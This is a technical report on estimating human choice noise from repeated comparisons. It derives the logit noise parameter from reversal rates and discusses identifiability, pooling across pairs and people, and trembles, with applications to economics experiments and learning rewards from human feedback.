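# Measuring human choice noise by asking the same comparison more than once

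## What repeated choices can measure

People who face the same two options twice do not always make the same choice. Researchers measure this inconsistency by asking a person to make the same comparison at least twice and counting how often the answers differ. Psychologists and economists have used such changes of answer since the middle of the twentieth century to study how random human decisions are. The question now also matters to researchers who train computer systems on human judgments.

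Suppose a woman is asked to choose between lottery A, which pays $5.00 with probability 7/24, and lottery B, which pays $4.75 with probability 8/24. Both lotteries come from an experiment reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). She picks A. Twenty minutes and several dozen other questions later, she sees the same pair again and picks B, although she has learned nothing new about the lotteries. If she had firmly preferred one lottery and always acted on that preference, she would have picked it both times. The experimenter can therefore conclude that her choice contains some variation, without knowing which lottery suits her better or by how much.

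### The logit rule and its noise parameter

Economists describe how much a person values an option by a number, its utility. Let D be the utility of A minus the utility of B for this particular person. In a theory without noise she picks A whenever D is above zero. The logit choice rule replaces this certainty with a probability p of picking A on one presentation:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−βD))

The noise parameter β is zero or positive. At β = 0, p is 1/2 whatever the value of D, so she chooses at random. When β is very large, she picks the better option almost every time, even if it is only slightly better. Between these extremes, p depends strongly on the size of D. With β = 1, a utility difference of 0.5 gives p = 0.62, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The same person, with the same β, can therefore choose almost at random between one pair of lotteries and almost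 always pick the better option from another.

Her behaviour depends on β and D only through their product, the scaled difference x = βD, which equals the log-odds of choosing A, ln(p/(1 − p)). Doubling β while halving every utility difference leaves all her choice probabilities unchanged, so a value of β means little until the units of utility are fixed.

Reward learning uses the same rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program infers what it should aim for from people's judgments, often by asking which of two behaviours a person prefers. D is then the difference in reward between the behaviours, and researchers call β the rationality coefficient. The name is a little misleading, since a low β means only that answers vary, which can happen when a person with sensible goals is tired.

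The value of β determines how much a learner should conclude from an answer. Suppose the learner is undecided between D = 1 and D = −1 and the person picks A. That answer favours D = 1 by a factor of exp(β), which is about 20 to 1 if β is 3 and only 1.6 to 1 if β is 0.5. A learner that assumes too high a β will mistake slips for preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), one advantage of interactive feedback over demonstrations is that a learner can use its queries to separate preferences from irrelevant noise. Repeating a question is one of the simplest queries for this purpose.

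### Why one answer per comparison is not enough

Suppose a researcher shows a participant 100 different pairs of lotteries, each pair once, and the participant picks the lottery with the lower average payout in 30 of them. The participant may want the highest average payout and have made 30 errors. Or they may like large prizes, or dislike risk, and have made no errors at all. If the researcher leaves the participant's utilities open and no lottery appears in more than one pair, an error-free account always fits, because the researcher can give each chosen lottery a higher utility than the rejected one and make β arbitrarily large. This account fits better than any noisy one because it assigns every observed answer a probability close to 1.

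Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, gave 17 Stanford students a series of choices between small wagers, including 249 between wagers of unequal average value. No student always took the wager with the higher average. When they took the lower one, twelve leaned towards wagers with a wide spread of outcomes and five towards wagers with a narrow spread. Each pair appeared only once, so although these leanings look like taste, we can't tell whether a student would have given the same answer again.

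Asking the same person to make the same comparison again (a repeat) helps distinguish noise from unusual tastes. Someone with unusual tastes and no noise gives the same unusual answer again, whereas a noisy person sometimes gives a different one. We don't need to know D because it is the same both times, as long as the person's tastes don't change.

A person may change her answer because her β is low or because the two options are nearly tied. The frequency of such changes determines only the size of x, so it cannot separate β from D. It also does not show which option she prefers, since a person who picks A nine times in ten changes her answer as often as one who picks B nine times in ten. Two matching answers are weak evidence, because someone who answered by flipping a coin would still match half the time.

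The woman with the two lotteries may simply be indifferent between them. Davidson and Marschak thought this reading would make indifference "all-pervasive" in practice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested it on 308 people in Britain and Germany, who saw 15 menus of lotteries five times each. About a quarter of them behaved throughout as if they were maximizing a fixed utility, with ties allowed, and roughly half of that group revealed at least one tie. Indifference therefore explains some of the changes, but most people's choices did not fit a stable ranking even with ties allowed.

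### Reversals and self-consistency

A reversal occurs when a person chooses A over B on one presentation and B over A on another. The reversal rate, r, is the share of pairs of presentations of one comparison on which the two answers differ. A comparison shown twice gives one pair. If it is shown three times and the answers are A, A and B, two of the three pairs differ and r is 2/3. Self-consistency is 1 minus r, the share of pairs on which the answers match. People who work with labelled data also call it intra-annotator agreement. Answering by coin flip gives an expected self-consistency of 50%, so 60% is only 10 percentage points above chance.

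The word "reversal" has another meaning in the study of decisions that is easy to confuse with this one. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, compared what people choose with what they are willing to bid. Studies of this kind typically use one bet with a high chance of a modest prize and another with a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downward, but have no such natural starting point when they choose. They repeated the work in Las Vegas and called these reversals "response-induced" (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972).

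This "preference reversal phenomenon" can occur without noise. Choosing and pricing are different questions, so a person could choose the safe bet every time and price the risky one higher every time. In this report, a reversal means a changed answer to the identical question. The literature does not always use separate terms for the two. For example, *Empirical Tests of Intransitivity Predicted by Models of Risky Choice* uses "preference reversals" for changed answers to repeats of the same choice.

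Self-consistency also differs from agreement between people. If one annotator always prefers the shorter of two texts and another always prefers the longer, each has a self-consistency of 100%, but they never agree. Their disagreement comes from different tastes, and counting it as noise would make the estimate of β far too low for both.

### The first experiments with repeated choices

Researchers who study decisions borrowed repeated comparison from the study of the senses. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone asked people to compare stimuli, such as the brightness of two lights, and observed that their judgments of the same pair varied. He ranked the stimuli by how often people judged one greater than another. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes how the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee applied this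 approach to money.

Their aim was to measure utility, and for that they had to find bets to which a person was indifferent. Nobody can see indifference directly, since a person either takes a bet or turns it down. Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, therefore made the same offer many times and defined a person as indifferent when she accepted it half the time. Each bet cost 5 cents if it lost and paid a stated prize if it won. They set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If a person accepts half the time when the chance of winning is one in three, then

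0 = (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)u(prize)

and the prize has a utility of 2. By changing the odds and the prizes they traced out a utility curve for each person. Fourteen people completed the experiment over about four months, according to Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*. One Harvard student chose so erratically that Mosteller and Nogee could find no curve for him.

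Mosteller and Nogee used the variation in a person's choices to find the offer that person accepted half the time. The logit rule also uses the choices on either side of that point, because β determines how quickly the person goes from usually refusing to usually accepting as the offer improves.

Davidson and Marschak made this link between frequency and value explicit. In their theory, a person picks a over b more often than c over d exactly when the utility difference between a and b is larger. The logit rule also has this property. Davidson and Marschak saw that the link fails when a choice is certain. People will always take six cents over five and always take $5,000 over nothing, but it would be absurd to infer that the two differences in utility are equal. So when a person always chooses the same option, the frequency of that choice puts no upper limit on how strongly they prefer it.

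Davidson and Marschak had planned to estimate choice probabilities by repeating pairs of wagers. The wagers in each pair had the same average value, so they could expect many reversals, but people in their pilot study almost always gave the same answer again. Participants' remarks suggested that they remembered their earlier answers, even though the experimenters had swapped the order of the wagers and placed other offers in between. In the main experiment, Davidson and Marschak never repeated a pair and instead looked for cycles, in which a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. Each student saw 76 triples of wagers for this test. Random choice would have produced 19 cycles on average, and the students averaged 10.4.

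Cycles are a poor substitute for repeats, however, because a person can produce them on purpose or by following a rule. To show this, Tversky selected eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates whose answers in a first session hinted at a cycle, and over five weekly sessions he showed them every pair of five gambles 20 times. The gambles formed a chain in which each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. One student picked the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of presentations at every step of the chain, but only 15% of the time when he chose between the gambles at its two ends. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because of his statistical analysis. Whether or not his conclusion holds, a cycle may come from noise or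 from a rule like this student's, and researchers can distinguish the two only by repeating the comparisons.

Tversky's figures also show how much one person's reversal rate can depend on the comparison. Another of his students chose lottery A over lottery B, the pair from the beginning of this section, in 10 of 20 presentations. Twenty presentations make 190 pairs of choices, and the two choices differ in 100 of them, so r is 0.53. When the same student chose between the two ends of the chain, he picked the larger prize once in 20 presentations, so r is 0.10. The rate was probably lower because the two ends of the chain differed more in value to him, not because he chose more carefully.

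### The two assumptions

To infer noise from a count of reversals, a researcher has to assume that p stays constant from one presentation to the next. Suppose a person is certain to pick A in March and, after a real change of taste, certain to pick B in April. She will always reverse, but neither answer contains any noise. Tversky held that people contradict themselves even when their tastes do not change systematically through learning or the order of the questions. But Dohmen and Gerasimou found that nearly twice as many of their participants chose in line with a strict ranking at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, without any feedback. A single p cannot describe both the early and the late answers of participants whose choices became more consistent during the experiment.

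The independence assumption is that, given p, the second answer does not depend on the first. Memory can violate this assumption, as Davidson and Marschak's pilot suggests. A person who answers at random the first time and then repeats that answer from memory will look perfectly consistent. Tversky mixed in an equal number of pairs of irrelevant gambles to make earlier choices harder to recall, and afterwards his students were not sure whether any pair had come up more than once. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Spacing the presentations gives people time to forget their earlier answers, but it also gives their tastes more time to change, so p may not stay constant.

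## From a reversal rate to a logit noise parameter

If p is constant and the answers are independent, we can calculate a choice probability from a reversal rate. If the logit rule also holds, we can then calculate the size of the scaled difference x.

### Two answers from one person

The woman with lotteries A and B picks A with probability p each time she sees the pair. Her answers can differ in two ways. She picks A and then B with probability p(1 − p), or B and then A with probability (1 − p)p. Her expected reversal rate is the sum of the two:

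r = 2p(1 − p)

The rate peaks at 0.5 when p is 1/2 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. To recover p from r, we solve the quadratic equation 2p² − 2p + r = 0. Its two solutions add up to 1, one for each lottery she might favour, and the larger one is

p = (1 + √(1 − 2r))/2

This is the probability p that she picks her usual choice. Under the logit rule, |x| is the log odds of that choice, ln(p/(1 − p)).

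We can also go from r to |x| in one step. Under the logit rule p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and 1 − p = 1/(1 + exp(x)), so

r = 2/((1 + exp(−x))(1 + exp(x))) = 2/(2 + exp(x) + exp(−x)) = 1/(1 + cosh x)

Here cosh x, the hyperbolic cosine, is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). Solving for x gives

|x| = arcosh(1/r − 1)

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh (ACOSH in most spreadsheets). Since cosh x and cosh(−x) are equal, the formula gives the size of x without its sign.

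If the reversal rate r is 0.32, then 1 − 2r = 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and p = (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. This means the woman picks her usual lottery four times in five. The odds are therefore 4 to 1, so |x| = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The direct formula gives the same value, because 1/0.32 − 1 = 2.125 and arcosh(2.125) ≈ 1.39.

| Reversal rate r | Self-consistency | Larger choice probability | Odds | Scaled difference, absolute value |
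|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.947 | 17.9 to 1 | 2.89 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.887 | 7.9 to 1 | 2.06 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.854 | 5.8 to 1 | 1.76 |
| 0.32 | 68% | 0.800 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.724 | 2.6 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.500 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

A person's reversal rate r is higher than her error rate, the share of presentations in which she picks her less favoured option, because one error is enough to make a pair of answers differ. Someone who reverses 20% of the time makes an error in only 11% of presentations. When r is small, the error rate is about r/2.

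The table applies to one person and one comparison. Further analysis is needed if the reversal rate is an average over many comparisons, or if the person sometimes answers at random regardless of the options.

### More than two presentations

Suppose the woman sees the pair k times and picks A on m of them. The k answers form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the two answers differ in m(k − m) of those pairs. The share that differ is

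r̂ = 2m(k − m)/(k(k − 1))

where the hat marks an estimate. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals r. Each pair of answers differs with probability 2p(1 − p), and averages add up correctly even though the pairs share answers.

Putting the observed frequency m/k into 2p(1 − p) gives, on average, (k − 1)/k times the true reversal rate. The average estimate is therefore 5% too low with 20 presentations and 50% too low with two.

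An unbiased estimate of r can still give an unusable estimate of x. With two presentations, r̂ can only be 0, which converts to an infinite |x|, or 1, which is outside the range of the formula. With three, r̂ is 0 or 2/3, and 2/3 is also outside the range. Four presentations can also give r̂ = 0.5, which converts to |x| = 0. One person's answers to one comparison can give a finite |x| above zero only with at least five presentations, and with five the answers must split four to one. In that case r̂ is 0.40 and |x| is 0.96, whereas the log-odds of the raw frequency, 4/5, are 1.39. These two reasonable methods disagree by that much because five answers contain very little information.

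The methods give closer estimates as k grows. Tversky's student who picked the larger prize once in 20 presentations has r̂ = 0.10, which gives |x| = 2.89, while the raw frequency gives 2.94. With that many presentations, the raw frequency is also more informative because it shows which gamble he prefers.

Some studies present each comparison three times and publish the share of cases in which a person changed her answer at least once. That share is larger than r. She avoids any change only by picking A three times or B three times, so the probability of at least one change is

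1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p) = 1.5r

We recover r by dividing the published share by 1.5. For the woman with r = 0.32, the share would be 0.48. Mistaking 0.48 for the reversal rate would give an |x| of 0.41 and imply that she picks her usual lottery 60% of the time. The correct figures are 1.39 and 80%.

Dividing by 1.5 also works for an average over people or comparisons, because with three presentations the probability of at least one change is an exact multiple of r. With more presentations it no longer is. For five, the probability is 2.5r(1 − r/2), which for the same woman is 0.67. Someone who flips a coin each time would change at least once in 75% of cases with three presentations and in 94% with five. A large share of people who "changed their minds" may therefore be due more to the number of presentations than to the people.

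### How precise the estimate is

Take n independent repeats of one comparison, that is, n separate pairs of presentations that share no answers. Each pair either differs or matches, so the standard error of the estimated reversal rate is

√(r(1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.32 and n = 100, the standard error of r is 0.047. Differentiating r = 1/(1 + cosh x) shows that a small change in r changes |x| by 1/(r√(1 − 2r)) times as much. At r = 0.32 that factor is 5.2, so the standard error of |x| is 0.24.

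The factor is smallest at r = 1/3, where it is also about 5.2. With 100 repeats, the standard error of |x| is 0.34 at r = 0.10, 0.26 at r = 0.20, 0.24 at its minimum near r = 0.29, and 0.27 at r = 0.40. In the worked example, a 95% interval for |x| runs from about 0.9 to 1.9, so the odds that the woman chooses her usual lottery could be as low as 2.5 to 1 or higher than 6 to 1.

When a researcher presents one comparison many times, the pairs of answers are not all independent repeats. Twenty presentations make 190 pairs, and putting n = 190 into the formula gives a standard error for r of 0.034 when r is 0.32. The true standard error is 0.11, because the pairs reuse the same 20 answers. Using all 190 pairs is still better than splitting the answers into ten separate pairs, which would give a standard error of 0.15.

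The conversion becomes unreliable at both ends of the table. When r is close to zero, |x| is roughly ln(2/r), so each halving of r adds about 0.7 to |x|. One reversal in 100 repeats gives an |x| of 5.3 and two give 4.6, though the difference between one and two is mostly luck. With no reversals, the estimate is infinite, and a researcher can give only a lower bound. If 20 repeats produce no reversal, a one-sided 95% limit puts r below 0.14 and |x| above 2.5, so the true |x| might be 3 or 30.

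The size of x is hard to estimate near r = 0.5 because the curve is flat at its top. For small x, the reversal rate is about 0.5 − x²/8, so a person with |x| = 0.4 has an expected rate of 0.48, barely distinguishable from the 0.5 expected of someone choosing at random. It takes 2,500 repeats for that gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors.

Sampling error can also push the estimate above 0.5, where 1 − 2r is negative and the formula has no solution. Tversky's student who split his 20 choices evenly has r̂ = 0.53, although independent answers cannot have an expected rate above 0.5. The usual remedy is to set |x| to zero, but this creates a bias. For someone who answers by flipping a coin, we record |x| = 0 when the estimate is 0.55 and |x| = 0.65 when it is 0.45, so the average is above zero even though the true value is zero. A rate that stays well above 0.5 over many repeats suggests that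 the answers are not independent, for instance because the person alternates on purpose.

It is therefore safer to compute a confidence interval for r and convert its two ends to values of |x| than to attach a standard error to |x|.

### Why repeats do not give β alone

Since answers depend only on the product βD, the woman with |x| = 1.39 might have β = 1 and a utility difference D of 1.39, or β = 2 and a D of 0.69. No number of repeats of the same comparison could distinguish these two cases.

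Bengs and Hüllermeier (2020) make this point for a more general setting in *Preselection Bandits*. They study a learner that offers a user a short list of options, as a search engine does, and observes which one the user picks. Each option i has a positive utility vᵢ, and the user picks it with a probability proportional to vᵢ raised to the power γ, which they call the degree of preciseness. For two options, this is the logit rule, where γ replaces β and D is the difference between the logarithms of the two utilities. They note that the utilities and γ are "not separately identifiable", so no amount of choice data could determine both.

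Bengs and Hüllermeier cite a textbook for this claim without proving it, but the proof is short. If we double γ and replace every vᵢ by its square root, each power vᵢ^γ stays the same, and so does every choice probability for lists of any length. Showing people longer lists therefore can't separate γ from the utilities. The choices do determine the utilities if the researcher fixes γ and sets the highest utility to 1.

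Economists often write the rule with other letters. In Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter*, a course note on the logit model, μ is the noise parameter, and the βs are taste coefficients that measure how much each feature of an option contributes to its utility. Choice data determine only the products of μ with those coefficients, so researchers commonly set μ to 1. Bierlaire warns that the parameter still exists and matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. If a researcher estimates coefficients from distracted people, the coefficients come out small because they reflect the noise as well as people's tastes. Using them to forecast the choices of more attentive people would put too many choices near 50–50.

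We can predict how the woman will choose between A and B from x alone, but to calculate how much utility she loses through her mistakes, we also need β, which is still unknown. If she picks the worse lottery one time in five, her average loss per choice is 0.2 × |D|, or 0.2 × 1.39/β. That is 0.28 units of utility if β is 1 and 0.14 if β is 2.

The noise parameter can also change which options a learner should show. In one example from *Preselection Bandits*, five options have utilities of 1, 0.681, 0.572, 0.543 and 0.171, and the learner may show three. At γ = 1, the best list contains the two best options and the worst. The worst option attracts few choices, so including it instead of the third-best makes the user more likely to pick the best. At γ = 0.05, the user picks almost at random, and the learner should show the top three. With only the products, a learner cannot distinguish these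 two cases, so Bengs and Hüllermeier have it choose a value of γ in advance.

### Comparing two conditions

Ratios avoid the problem. Suppose the woman makes the same comparison when she is rested and when she is tired, and D is the same in both conditions. Then

β(tired)/β(rested) = |x|(tired)/|x|(rested)

and the unknown D cancels. If her reversal rate is 0.20 when rested and 0.32 when tired, the ratio is 1.39/2.06 = 0.67, so fatigue has reduced β by a third. Nobody needs to know the units of utility. Precision is again a concern, because with 100 independent repeats in each condition a 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.44 to 1.02, which just includes no change at all.

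It is harder to justify the claim that D stayed the same. Fatigue might make her care less about the size of the prize, which would bring the two lotteries closer in value and raise her reversal rate without any change in β. Testing several comparisons helps because a change in β multiplies every |x| by the same factor, whereas a change of taste usually affects some comparisons more than others. If |x| falls by a third on every pair, a lower β is the simpler explanation, but her choices would change in exactly the same way if she came to care a third less about everything.

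For the same reason, we can't use reversal rates on a pair to compare how noisy two people are, though this comparison is common. Suppose one person has a reversal rate of 0.10 on a pair and another has 0.32. The ratio of their scaled differences is about 2 to 1, but the first person isn't necessarily less noisy, since the second may just see less difference between the options. Within one person, if β is constant, the ratio of |x| on two pairs is the ratio of the two utility differences, or of the person's strength of preference on the two pairs.

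### Fixing the scale

To obtain β itself, a researcher has to fix one utility difference. The simplest way is to set the difference between A and B to one unit by convention, which makes the woman's β 1.39 per unit. Every other difference in her utilities follows in the same units. This β describes her well enough, but we cannot compare it with another person's, because the unit is the difference between A and B as she sees it.

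Money looks like a better unit, but β is hard to estimate per dollar. If two offers are identical except that one pays a dollar more, the utility difference D is one dollar, but people almost never reverse such choices. Davidson and Marschak's case of six cents against five is an example, and a reversal rate of zero gives no finite estimate of β. We therefore often learn least from repeats when we know D best. Using the average payouts of lotteries produces more reversals, but then the researcher has to assume that people care only about the average.

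Another way to estimate β is to tell a participant what the reward is and ask for feedback that serves it, for example by comparing two routes across a grid whose cells are worth known amounts. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, using four calibration rewards with five requests for feedback on each. They then chose the β that made the participant's answers most probable. If route A is worth two points more than route B and participants pick A in 80% of presentations, β is 1.39/2, or about 0.69 per point.

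This method doesn't need repeats, because the researcher knows the correct answer and can count a single wrong answer as an error. But it assumes that people are as careful when they pursue an assigned goal as when they express their own preferences. Adding up the points along a route is a different task from deciding which of two essays is better, and there is no obvious reason for β to be the same in both. We could repeat some comparisons in each task and measure both reversal rates, but D would also differ between the tasks, which is the usual problem with comparing reversal rates.

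Any known utility difference is enough to estimate β, so Kaufmann and colleagues slightly overstate the requirement when they cite *Preselection Bandits* for the claim that a calibration reward is needed. They are right that such knowledge is rare. They consider calibration infeasible for most tasks and regard a practical method for estimating β as an open problem. Ghosal and colleagues mention that one could also estimate β from feedback about an unknown reward, by averaging over all the rewards the person might have. The unit of utility then comes from the range of rewards that the researcher considers plausible, so doubling that range would halve the estimate of β from the same answers.

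### The probit version

The step from r to p does not depend on the logit rule, so a researcher who prefers another rule has to change only the step from p to the scaled difference. In the probit model, which goes back to Thurstone, a person perceives the utility difference with a normally distributed error. If s is the standard deviation of that error, then p = Φ(D/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The conversion becomes

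|D|/s = Φ⁻¹((1 + √(1 − 2r))/2)

At r = 0.32, the probit gives 0.84 and the logit gives 1.39. Over the reversal rates in the table, the logit figure is 1.6 to 1.8 times the probit figure, so a researcher can roughly convert one into the other. The probit doesn't make D and s any easier to identify separately, because doubling both leaves p unchanged.

Theoretical work on reward learning also uses a linear rule. Kaufmann and colleagues list it and the logit as the two most common rules. The linear rule sets p to (1 + x)/2, with p kept between 0 and 1. Under this rule, |x| = √(1 − 2r), which is 0.6 in the worked example.

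### Testing the logit rule with three pairs

One comparison can't show which rule is correct, because each of them can match any value of p. Three linked comparisons can. Let the woman also choose between B and a third lottery C, and between A and C. If each lottery has a single utility, then the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, D(AC) = D(AB) + D(BC). Multiplying by β gives a prediction about her log-odds:

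x(AC) = x(AB) + x(BC)

Equivalently, the odds multiply. If she picks A over B with odds of 4 to 1, and B over C with odds of 4 to 1, she should pick A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. We don't need to know β for this, because it scales all three terms equally.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* that every logistic regression on choice data assumes the Luce rule, under which people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight. An option with utility u has weight exp(βu), so the Luce rule and the logit are the same model, and the additivity test checks an assumption behind a very large number of published estimates. With more than three options, the log-odds around any closed loop of pairs, such as A against B, B against C, C against D and D against A, must sum to zero. If no pairs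 in a design form a loop, the data cannot fail the test, because some set of utilities will always fit.

The test needs both the signs and the sizes of the log-odds, so the researcher should record which option the person chose, not just whether the answer changed. With reversal rates alone, we can only check whether the largest |x| equals the sum of the other two.

Some failures of additivity are easy to see. Tversky's student picked the larger prize in 75% to 85% of presentations at each of the four steps of the chain, so his log-odds were at least 1.1 per step. These should add up to at least 4.4 between the two ends of the chain, which corresponds to choosing the larger prize about 99% of the time. He chose it 15% of the time, for log-odds of −1.7. The logit rule can't fit this result with any value of β, and neither can the probit or linear rule, because all three assume that each gamble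 has one fixed utility.

Telling the rules themselves apart is much harder. In the example with two steps of 80%, the logit predicts that the woman picks A over C 94.1% of the time, the probit predicts 95.4% and the linear rule predicts 100%. A single choice of C over A would contradict the linear rule. To separate the logit from the probit by two standard errors, a researcher would need about 1,400 presentations of A against C, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly. A more realistic experiment, with 20 presentations of each pair, would leave a standard error of about 1.2 on the difference between x(AC) and the sum of the other two. It would readily detect the student's pattern, but it could easily miss a β half as large on one of the three pairs.

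## Pooling reversals over many pairs and many people

Researchers often have one repeat of each of many pairs, from many people, and rarely have a hundred repeats of one pair from one person. A single repeat gives a reversal rate of 0 or 1, which they cannot convert into a scaled difference. Averaging all the rates and then converting the average always produces a number, but that number may not describe any of the pairs or people.

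### Averaging over pairs

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples answers 100 pairs of lotteries twice each. She picks at random in half of the pairs (r = 0.5) and always makes the same choice in the other half (r = 0). Her average reversal rate is 0.25, which converts to |x| = 1.76, or odds of 5.8 to 1, but no pair has those odds.

Less extreme mixtures also distort the result. Two pairs with reversal rates of 0.10 and 0.40 have scaled differences of 2.89 and 0.96, which average 1.93. Their average reversal rate is again 0.25, so the pooled figure of 1.76 is too low. Above r = 1/3, the conversion curve bends the other way and the pooled figure is too high. Rates of 0.35 and 0.49 convert to 1.23 and 0.28, which average 0.76, but their average rate of 0.42 gives a pooled figure of 0.85.

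Two presentations per pair cannot reveal such a mixture, because we expect 25 reversals in 100 pairs whether every pair has r = 0.25 or half of them have r = 0.5. Three presentations don't help either, since the chance of a split answer is 1.5r for every pair and the total depends only on the average r. With four presentations, the chance that the answers split two against two is

6p²(1 − p)² = 1.5r²

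If every pair has r = 0.25, about 9% of the pairs should split evenly, compared with 19% in the half-and-half mixture. Dividing the share of even splits by 1.5 gives an estimate of the average of r², and subtracting the square of the average r from that estimate gives the variance of r across pairs.

The average also depends on which pairs the researcher picked. Suppose we could measure two people's utilities in the same units, and the first has β = 2 and the second β = 1. The first answers pairs with a utility difference of 0.5, so |x| = 1 and r = 0.39. The second answers pairs with a difference of 3, so |x| = 3 and r = 0.09. The second person is noisier but reverses less than a quarter as often, because her pairs were easier. Reversal rates from different sets of pairs therefore can't be used to compare people's β.

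Using the same questions in two conditions is better, but pooling still biases the ratio of the two βs. If one pair has |x| = 0.5, another has |x| = 4, and fatigue halves β, the average reversal rate rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and the |x| estimated from it falls from 1.75 to 1.22. The estimated ratio is 0.70, although the true ratio is 0.50 for both pairs.

### Averaging over people

Pooling over people adds a second problem, because answers can differ between people even when no one is noisy. Suppose 70% of answers to a pair favour A. Everyone may have p = 0.7, which gives r = 0.42. Or 70% of people may always choose A and the other 30% always choose B, which gives r = 0. If each person answers once, the two populations produce the same data. A logit model that assumes everyone has the same tastes would estimate x as ln(7/3) = 0.85 and predict that 42% of repeats reverse, even if none do.

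Repeats let us measure how much people differ. Let P be the average of p over the population, so P is also the overall share of answers that favour A. If we take one answer from each of two people picked at random, the answers differ with probability

d = 2P(1 − P)

This is the expected disagreement between two people. The expected reversal rate is the average of 2p(1 − p) over people. The average of p² equals P² + Var(p), so

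r = 2(P − P² − Var(p)) = d − 2Var(p)

and therefore

Var(p) = (d − r)/2

If everyone has the same p, people disagree with themselves as often as they disagree with each other, and the variance is zero. If nobody is noisy, r = 0 and the variance reaches its maximum, P(1 − P).

Suppose that 70% of answers favour A and 20% of repeats reverse. Then d = 0.42 and Var(p) = 0.11, so the choice probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.33. The ratio r/d is 0.48, so a person reverses their own answer about half as often as two people disagree with each other. The correlation between a person's two answers is 1 − r/d, or 0.52.

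These figures give the spread of the choice probabilities but not their distribution. They fit a population in which 70% of people pick A about 92% of the time and 30% pick it about 19% of the time. They also fit one in which 50% always pick A, 10% always pick B and 40% pick each option half the time. More presentations per person would help tell these populations apart. A large variance also doesn't prove that tastes conflict. If everyone prefers A by the same amount but some people are much noisier than others, p will range from just above 0.5 to nearly 1.

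Differences between people can also hide the effect of an experimental treatment. Moffatt (2020), in *Experimetrics*, a survey of statistical methods for experimental economics, warns that if half the population responds positively to a treatment and half negatively, a test that assumes a common response may find nothing. Repeating the same comparison would help detect such an effect. Suppose everyone initially chooses option A with probability p = 0.5, and the treatment raises p to 0.8 for half of them and lowers it to 0.2 for the other half. The overall share choosing A stays at 50%, but the reversal rate falls from 0.50 to 0.32.

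Pooling can create an effect that no individual shows. The common ratio effect is a change in people's choices between a safer and a riskier lottery when the experimenter divides both chances of winning by the same number. Expected utility theory, which values a lottery by the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, does not allow preferences to change this way. Dividing both chances by four, for example, divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the same lottery is still preferred.

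Now suppose 60% of people prefer the safer lottery with a scaled difference of 2, and 40% prefer the riskier one with a scaled difference of 6. All of them follow expected utility and the logit rule. With the original chances, 53% of answers favour the safer lottery. After the division, the scaled differences are 0.5 and 1.5, and only 45% of answers favour it. The majority answer has switched even though nobody's preference has changed. The strength of the minority's preference made little difference at first, because those people already picked the riskier lottery almost every time, but it matters more when everyone chooses less consistently.

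To rule out such explanations from pooled data, a researcher must restrict how people may differ. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) tested six restrictions on choice probabilities in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, using data on the common ratio effect. Two held up, one for pooled data and one for individual data, but neither was among the restrictions on differences between people that give the pooled analysis its power. This is a good reason to record who gave each answer and to repeat some questions, rather than assume that differences between people average out.

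### Trembles

Under the logit rule, reversals become very rare when one option is much better than the other. In practice, a person may press the wrong key or stop reading, however obvious the choice. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, define a tremble as a decision that someone makes completely at random, without regard to the features of the options. If a tremble occurs with probability ω, the choice probability becomes

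p = (1 − ω)/(1 + exp(−x)) + ω/2

The last term is ω/2 because a random answer still lands on A half the time. For an obvious choice, the logit part is practically 1, so p = 1 − ω/2 and

r = 2(1 − ω/2)(ω/2) = ω(1 − ω/2)

With ω = 0.1, a person picks the obviously worse option in 5% of presentations and reverses in 9.5% of repeats, and making the choice easier will not reduce either figure.

If we ignore trembles, we attribute these reversals to a small scaled difference. The table compares the true |x| with the value we would calculate from the reversal rate when ω = 0.1.

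| True scaled difference, absolute value | Reversal rate without trembles | Reversal rate with ω = 0.1 | Calculated scaled difference if we ignore trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 2.90 |

The calculated value can never exceed ln 19 = 2.94, because the odds of picking the better option never exceed 19 to 1. The loss is 11% in the first row and more than half in the last, so trembles lower the estimate of β most when the questions are easy. For a pair with a known utility difference of 10 and β = 1, the chance of a wrong choice under the logit rule is about 1 in 22,000. If people actually choose wrongly one time in 20, a model without trembles fits that error rate only if β falls to 0.29.

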